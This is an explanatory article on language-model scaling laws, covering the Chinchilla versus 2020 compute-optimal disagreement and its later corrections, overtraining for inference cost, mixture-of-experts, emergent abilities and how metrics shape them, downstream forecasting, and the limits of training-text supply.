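Hoffmann and colleagues first tested their rule on a small scale, training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and the other had 4.74 billion, close to what they took the 2020 paper to recommend. The smaller model reached a lower loss. The 2020 rule as Porian and colleagues quote it gives about 7.8 billion parameters for this budget, so the comparison, if anything, favored the 2020 rule.

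The expensive test was Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text.

| Test | Gopher (280B) | Chinchilla (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| TruthfulQA (no examples given) | 29.5% | 43.6% |
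| PIQA (common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average was also above the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla. Because it is smaller than Gopher, Chinchilla also uses about a quarter as much compute to process or generate each token.

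The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new split between model and data. Chinchilla trained on over four times as much text, so its training data is more likely to include some of the test passages, and Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the perplexity scores for that reason. They had also switched to a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's advantage must come from them, but two runs at this scale are too few to show exactly how much. Still, the team had correctly predicted which model would do better, using runs with at most a small fraction of the compute.

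### Why the two teams disagreed

Although both teams trained transformers on ordinary text and measured the same loss, one found 0.73 and the other 0.50. DeepMind attributed the gap to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero in a short warm-up and then lower it gradually over the rest of the run, which lets the model settle at a lower loss. In nearly every run, the 2020 team planned this decline for 131 billion tokens and used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the estimates overstated the loss of a run designed to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were noticeably worse when the planned length exceeded the run's actual length by more than about 25%.

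The explanation is plausible, but two studies from 2024 found that the timing of the decline has little effect on the best split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of the explanation, tracing the 2020 error to extrapolation from the early part of training.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) points to a difference in how the teams counted parameters. The 2020 team left out the embedding table, and DeepMind included it. The table grows in proportion to a network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width, so the table makes up most of a tiny model and almost none of a huge one. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside the table has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million outside it has 20 million. Leaving out the table therefore makes a 3.5-fold increase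 in size look tenfold, so the best model size seems to grow much faster with compute than it does.

They checked this without training any large models. They used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial training curves for the range of sizes in the 2020 paper, counted parameters as that paper did, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of DeepMind's constants they used. They also trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted the embedding table's parameters and 0.74 when they didn't. When they changed the learning-rate schedule, the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49, as long as each model had a well-chosen learning rate.

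Porian and colleagues instead rebuilt the 2020 experiment and repaired it piece by piece, in more than 900 runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. They were aiming at 0.88, the exponent in the 2020 paper before its adjustment for batch size brought it down to 0.73. These are their results on one of two text collections:

| Change to the experiment | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
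| 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understates the model's compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and 90% for the smallest. The 2020 warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which is more than a small model on a small budget should train on in total. Such models needed extra text to get past the warm-up, which inflated the best number of tokens at low budgets and made that number appear to grow slowly as budgets increased. Batches of half a million tokens were also a problem because they gave a small model on a small budget only a few hundred updates.

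In the last row, the exponent matches DeepMind's even though the learning rate never declines. The implied best model size for Chinchilla's compute is also within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. A declining learning rate lowers the loss, by more in larger runs, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two laws. The two 2024 studies differ on how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap from 0.73 to it, while Porian and colleagues find that it is the largest of several causes and measure the gap from the unadjusted figure. Pearce and Song also used far smaller models.

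All of these errors are worst for small models, so they tilt the fitted line. An error of the same percentage at every size would only have shifted the line up or down. The tilt is barely visible in the range of the experiment, but when the line is extended to Gopher's budget, it raises the estimated best model size from 70 billion parameters to 800 billion.

### What survived from 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that loss falls predictably with compute, and they agreed with the advice to stop training early, differing only on how soon to stop. They also used the estimate C ≈ 6ND, and their fuller count of operations came within about 10% of it for the models they checked.

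The straight line from compute to loss is only an approximation. In the 2020 law, total loss falls as C^-0.057 before the batch-size adjustment, while in DeepMind's formula the part of the loss above its irreducible floor falls as roughly C^-0.16 to C^-0.18. Pearce and Song showed that the two results are closer than these exponents suggest. When they generated data for small models from DeepMind's formula, left out the embeddings and fitted a line without a floor, loss fell as C^-0.066 to C^-0.069. The loss of small models is so far above the floor that the curve still looks straight.

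### The error in DeepMind's formula

DeepMind's formula also had a problem. At Gopher's budget, it gave an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, while the training-curve method gave 67 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The team, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, didn't have the original data, so they read the position and color of each dot from the image file of a scatter plot in the DeepMind paper and converted the colors back into losses. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01.

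The published formula fit these points badly, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% for 100 billion tokens. The more basic fault was that the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and on that smaller scale it stopped before reaching the best values. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains why the paper gave such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that justifying that range would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

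Their own fit is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

Putting each set of constants into the solution derived above shows how much was at stake for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP:

| Basis for the split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 800 billion | 0.12 trillion | 0.15 |
| DeepMind, training curves | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| DeepMind, formula as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
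| DeepMind, formula before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The replication found a fitting error, and correcting it strengthened the main conclusion. DeepMind's three methods now agree, and the split they give between model size and data is very close to the one DeepMind used for its own model.

The refitted formula also suggests that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. It puts Gopher's loss at 2.00, of which 0.05 is due to limited size and 0.13 to limited data. For Chinchilla the two are almost equal, at about 0.08 each, and the total is 1.97. A model of about 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute, so the better split was equivalent to doubling compute, even though a difference of 0.03 looks small next to the gap in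 test scores. This gain came from research into how to train models, and developers could make it only once.

For the debate over scaling, the new floor may matter more than the new split. The estimate of the best possible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which puts Chinchilla 0.16 above the floor instead of the 0.23 that DeepMind's constants implied. Under the refit, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining gap, so ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss from 1.97 to about 1.92. The 2020 compute law, applied to the same starting point, would lower it to 1.76, which is below the new floor.

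### How far to trust a fit

The corrected constants are still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little text per parameter because the formula fit them so poorly, and including them raises the floor again, to 1.89. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also found in their own data that the best model size rose more slowly at high budgets than at low ones, so a straight line fitted to all the points may still overestimate the best size.

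The range of training runs included in a fit can affect the result as much as the arithmetic. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter and fitted DeepMind's formula to growing portions of the results. Using only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they got a value of 0.17 for the constant E, the floor on the loss, which would make text almost perfectly predictable. Using all the runs, they got 1.45. The fits to short runs also predicted larger gains from additional text than the long runs showed. These results are a reason for caution about treating E as a measured property of language.

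A formula can fit existing runs well and still predict the loss of larger models poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares DeepMind's formula with a new one that links the effects of size and data, as the 2020 joint formula did. On one large set of runs, DeepMind's formula explains 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one 99.8%. On models larger than those used for fitting, though, the error of DeepMind's formula is about three times that of the new one. The equal-compute method has critics as well. In a 2026 paper that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites, Czech and colleagues attribute systematic biases to the parabolas the method uses. A parabola is symmetric, but a loss curve formed by two terms with different exponents isn't, so the parabola's minimum may differ from the curve's.

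Text quality may also affect the best split between model and data. The Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for model size on one text collection and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's models saw some of it more than once. Li and colleagues list the best number of tokens per parameter as one of the questions on which published studies disagree.

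Much of this uncertainty matters little to developers, because in the refitted formula, halving or doubling the model's size at Gopher's budget raises the loss by only about 0.005. It matters more to forecasters, because the loss floor and the exponents determine how much improvement is left, and the same data support quite different values for them.

### Training past the optimum

Few developers now aim for 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that serves a model to millions of people may spend more on running it than on training it.

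Sardana and colleagues include the compute used to serve users, so the total over a model's life is 6ND plus 2N times the number of tokens it will process for them. They fix the loss the developer wants and look for the way to reach it with the least total compute, which reverses DeepMind's question.

Suppose a developer plans a model of 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens once it is in use. By DeepMind's formula, it should train on about 620 billion tokens. Training then takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and use takes another 5.2 × 10²². A model of 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about 1.3 trillion tokens. Training it takes more compute, at 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, but using it takes only 2.8 × 10²². Sardana and colleagues, using DeepMind's original constants, calculate that the smaller model saves 17% of the total compute. With the refitted constants,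 the saving is about 28%, because training is then a smaller share of the total.

The more a model is used, the further the cheapest choice shifts toward a smaller model trained on more text. To match the quality of a compute-optimal model of 30 billion parameters over 10 trillion tokens of use, the cheapest choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text as the larger model. Long chains of reasoning have the same effect because they multiply the number of tokens generated for each answer. The calculation assumes that the developer can predict demand before training.

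Harm de Vries suggested in 2023 that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size could not catch up with the compute-optimal one, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues saw no such limit. Their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and their larger models were still improving at the highest ratios tested. DeepMind's formula does imply a limit, because adding text does not shrink the size term. With the refitted constants, a model would need at least 1.9 billion parameters to match the 13-billion-parameter one.

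Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. For the version with 8 billion parameters, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the compute-optimal ratio. Training it took more compute than training Chinchilla. The refitted formula predicts that such a model would have a loss of about 2.02 on DeepMind's text, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.97, but Chinchilla would need almost nine times as much compute to run. "Agentic Large Language Models" describes models this far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained. Parameter counts have therefore become a poor guide to scale. A new model can be smaller than its predecessor and still have had far more training compute, so a smaller model doesn't show that its developer has given up on scaling.

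### Mixture-of-experts models

So far N has meant all of a model's parameters, because a standard or "dense" network uses every one of them on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token. Many of its layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

N then splits into two numbers. Total parameters determine how much memory the model takes up and, roughly, how much it can store. Active parameters, those used on a given token, determine the compute, so C is about 6 times the active parameters times D. A hypothetical model might have 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, and be trained on 8 trillion tokens. Training it would take a twentieth of the compute that a dense model of 400 billion parameters would need for the same text. It would have 20 tokens per total parameter,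 which looks compute-optimal, but 400 per active parameter, which looks heavily overtrained. The rule of 20 comes from dense models and doesn't specify which count to use.

Loss depends on both numbers, so a scaling law for these models needs another variable. Aidan Clark and colleagues fitted one in 2022, with loss as a function of model size and the number of experts, and found that extra experts helped less as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that this result might be too pessimistic because Clark's team, like the 2020 team, had trained every model on the same number of tokens. Training a large model on too little text understates the benefit of extra experts.

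Moving from a dense network to a mixture of experts changes the model's design. If the new model reaches a lower loss for the same compute, the improvement comes from the better design and is not evidence for scaling in the strict sense, even if the total parameter count has grown tenfold.

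## Whether lower loss brings new abilities

Because loss is an average over all kinds of text, a forecast of it doesn't show whether the next model can add five-digit numbers or find a bug in a program. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) write a model's probability of giving the correct answer to a question as exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is its cross-entropy on that answer given the question. ℓ has the same form as the pretraining loss, but the two can diverge, especially if the training text contained nothing like the question.

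Nearly all the evidence on this gap concerns scaling in the strict sense. The exceptions are studies that also let a model write out its reasoning or make many attempts.

### Abilities that appear above a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it, so nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the smaller models' scores. They gathered dozens of cases from published results, including these:

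| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition with written working, after further training | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Math word problems, gain from writing out steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- to 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
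| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds are rough, because developers train only a few sizes of each model. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an ability listed at 175 billion may have appeared anywhere in between. The thresholds also differ between model families. The ability to do 3-digit addition appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA. Wei and colleagues expect better training text to lower the threshold for an ability, and don't regard it as fixed.

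Some techniques help only large models. Writing out intermediate steps did not improve LaMDA's answers to math problems until the model had nearly 70 billion parameters. A researcher who tried the idea on a small model would have dropped it. Larger models can therefore make new methods useful, as well as improve the results of old ones.

The last row is the strongest argument for patience with scaling. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example. GPT-3's developers suspected the cause was its design, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a similarly large model that processes text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right approach and about eight times GPT-3's compute. But Wei and colleagues also list dozens of tasks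 on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is 50 tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵⁰. That is about 0.5% at p = 0.90 and about 60% at p = 0.99.

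| Chance of getting each token right | Whole 5-token answer right | Whole 50-token answer right | Average wrong tokens in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% | 0.05 |

The last column shows steady progress, while the 50-token column stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions and appearing unable to do the task at all.

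Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this account on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be changed to correct each answer, the scores improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact matches.

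In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit when the correct option has the highest probability. They also produced sudden jumps in ability in image models, where nobody had reported them. Networks that rebuilt compressed images improved steadily as they got larger, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

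A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a model's usefulness can jump even when the underlying improvement is smooth. The critique by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo matters more for forecasting, because a developer who tracks accuracy token by token has some warning of the jump. The warning is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, errors within an answer aren't independent. They also say they have not ruled out genuine emergence.

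Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed close to random. They considered this an incomplete explanation of the jumps in scores, because it didn't let anyone predict the scale at which scores would rise. Jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where small errors can't build up over a long answer.

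### Loss as a measure of ability

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes had about the same benchmark scores when their loss was equal. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. A further 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion training tokens, mostly fell on the same curves of score against loss. Xia and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2022 for Meta's OPT models, though only on some of the BIG-bench tasks.

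This helps explain why parameter thresholds vary. Du and colleagues' model with 1.5 billion parameters began to beat guessing on MMLU once its loss was low enough, although Wei and colleagues had put the threshold for the same benchmark at 70 billion parameters or more. The smaller model's full training run used about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-3's.

The correspondence between loss and ability holds only under controlled conditions. Du and colleagues kept the text, tokenization and network design fixed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss still tracks ability when the network design and even the tokenizer change, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A lower loss on different data may not mean a more capable model.

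Even with the data fixed, some abilities appeared only after loss fell past a threshold. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on those four, so a developer with only those results would have had no trend to extrapolate.

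Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from the scoring. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. But with four options, a model that gives 100% to a random one averages 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, so a model can improve its score a great deal by spreading its probability more evenly, without learning any answers. The scores fell below 0.75 only after the threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had shown that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when measured by Brier score, but some of that smooth improvement could also have come from more evenly spread probabilities.

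This is the best evidence that the metric doesn't explain every threshold. But Du and colleagues found a bend, after which scores climb gradually, and they tried continuous measures on only two of the four benchmarks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, but measures such as word length and vocabulary are quite different from the abilities people care about.

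Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of size: an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If an ability appears at a loss of η and the training text is fixed, the law with a floor from 2020 gives the model size needed:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

For example, if the exponent α is 0.35 and the threshold η is 0.40 above the floor L∞, an error of 0.05 in the floor changes the required size by a factor of about 1.5. A forecast that accurate would be usable, but nobody has a way to find η for an ability that no model has yet shown. OpenAI's 2026 claim that abilities appear at particular levels of loss doesn't provide one either. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may reach no new thresholds.

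### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that did well. For the first, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the fit to predict the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training set. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

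The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of problems that require writing short Python programs. This fit used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average logarithm of the pass rate, which gives extra weight to problems a model rarely solves, followed a power law. Before training ended, OpenAI registered predictions for six groups of problems sorted by difficulty. It reports that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

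OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method also needs problems that every model in the fit, including the smallest, can solve at least once in a large number of attempts. Making that many attempts can reveal a small success rate where a model had appeared to score zero, and researchers can then measure and extrapolate that rate.

OpenAI also gave an example of a misleading trend. Larger models had been doing worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI's report describes no advance forecast for the bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's exam results, since the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it. These results therefore seem to favor scaling in the strict sense, though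 outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size, data or compute.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6.

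A model can become worse at a question while its loss on the correct answer falls. In an invented example, the correct answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 as the model grows, which cuts the loss on it from 6.9 to 4.6, while the probability of a plausible wrong answer rises from 0.0005 to 0.02. The large model therefore picks the wrong answer, although the small one picked the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but that for a given probability on the right option, the probabilities on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

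The study measured how closely scores tracked compute on each question, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the answer options cut the share to about 40%. Converting to right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore the lost predictability, so continuous metrics do not always solve the problem, even though one had smoothed out the jumps in the 2023 paper.

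Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily cancel these shifts in probability either. A shift from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. Forecasting accuracy properly would require forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and it is unclear whether anyone can do that reliably.

### Predicting answers a model has to write

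Open-ended problems avoid the trouble with wrong options but bring others. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied 128 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using the Pythia family of models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, and fitted

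−log(pass-at-k) = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute and all three constants depend on k. With one attempt, α was about 0.12. With 10,000 attempts it was about 0.33, and the floor E had disappeared. More attempts therefore made the benefit of pretraining compute steeper and more regular, though someone still has to pick out the correct answer, and the attempts themselves take inference compute.

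The team then held out the largest model's score and predicted it from models trained with less compute. For pass rates with up to 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the largest model's compute, and even then the error in the logarithm of the pass rate was about 10%. A second formula, which used parameters and training tokens separately, fit the existing results more closely but predicted the largest model's score only about as well as the first. A third used the probability that a model assigns to a worked reference solution. Its constants stayed stable across about five orders of magnitude of compute, but a forecaster must first predict that probability for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

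The fitted floors are a good reason for caution in applying these formulas to larger models. For a single attempt, the compute formula has a floor of about 2, which would mean that no amount of compute could raise the success rate above 14%. The formula with parameters and tokens has a floor of 3.87, which would limit the success rate to 2%. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on the benchmark, though with help from solved examples and some of the benchmark's own training problems. Both formulas were fitted to small models trained with one recipe, so their floors don't establish what larger models can do.

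### How often the predictions fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend or suddenly jumped. The results for all 46 tasks come from one set of models and one experimental setup, although the 39% is sometimes treated as a general success rate for such forecasts.

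Changing that setup could alter the result for the same task. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean trend in another team's, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses were too close together. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one of two training collections looked better when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code.

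Later work differs on how predictable task performance is. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks scales predictably if one fits it directly to the training budget. Many earlier methods first predicted an intermediate quantity, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then converted it into accuracy. A month later, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved problem. Both papers can be right, since a method that works on benchmarks with regular trends may fail on others. *Small-Scale Experiments* likewise concludes that better metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

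### Which forecasts are sound

Average performance is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined results from dozens of benchmarks. A developer who keeps the data and recipe the same and uses ten times the compute can reasonably expect a somewhat better average score on tests where smaller models are already above chance and still well short of perfect. Extending the same curve by a factor of 10,000 is much riskier. OpenAI successfully forecast loss that far ahead, but it forecast coding performance only a thousandfold ahead, and the Pythia forecasts needed models within about a hundredfold of the target.

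Forecasting when a particular ability will arrive is much harder. It can work if current models sometimes succeed, as they do on most HumanEval problems, and the developer samples enough attempts to measure how often. When the success rate can't be distinguished from guessing, there is no trend to extend, even if the loss can be forecast. Flat scores can still rise with more scaling, as they did on Word in Context, but a falling loss doesn't show that they will. Even an accurate forecast of test scores can overstate how useful a model will be if, as Sutskever argued in 2025, models generalize poorly beyond the tests.

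## How far the supply of training text reaches

Forecasts of a larger model's loss assume that there will be enough text to train it on. If a developer keeps to about 20 tokens per parameter, the model has D/20 parameters, so C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D². The text needed then grows as the square root of compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
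| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 9.1 trillion |

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. The text needed for training grows with the square root of compute, so demand doubles every year. Overtraining raises demand further, since training at 100 tokens per parameter takes about 2.2 times as much text as training at 20 with the same compute.

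### How much text there is

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In the update, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) instead expect a single training run to use the whole stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

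In the full paper, which they first posted in 2022 and rewrote for the update, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues start from the size of Google's index. They estimate that it holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they get 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they expect that once duplicates are removed, developers can use 10% to 40% of the remaining text without making the model much worse. They then estimate that training on the same text several times multiplies the stock by three to five.

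Epoch's headline figure of 300 trillion tokens (with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) is a fifth of 510 trillion, or about 100 trillion, multiplied by three to account for repetition. Since the figure already includes repeated passes, multiplying it by four because models can train on the same text four times with little loss of benefit would count the repetition twice.

The forecast moved for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which made the stock of good text five times larger. Training on the same text repeatedly added another factor of two to five. But a stock 10 to 25 times larger lasts only about two and a half to four years longer if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, as they had since 2010. Because of this fast growth, errors in the estimated stock don't change the date much, and it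 depends more on how developers train. If they use five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the text lasts until 2027. At 100 times the optimal ratio, it would have run out in 2025, though developers normally overtrain only their smaller models that heavily.

Epoch AI's later estimates are more optimistic because they include images, video and audio as well as text. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that together these could supply the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Compute grows with the square of the data, so a fiftyfold uncertainty about tokens becomes a several-thousandfold uncertainty about compute. Villalobos and colleagues had put existing images at about 300 trillion token equivalents and video at about 1,350 trillion, which they judged too little to prevent a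 bottleneck.

### What a repeated token is worth

The allowance for repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens, and took some of them through the same text as many as 1,500 times. In some runs they fixed the amount of unique text and added parameters or passes. In others they fixed the compute and replaced fresh text with repeats. They then fitted DeepMind's loss formula with an effective number of tokens, D′, in place of D:

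D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each pass adds about 6% less than the one before. A matching formula discounts parameters beyond the number the unique text can support.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
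| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

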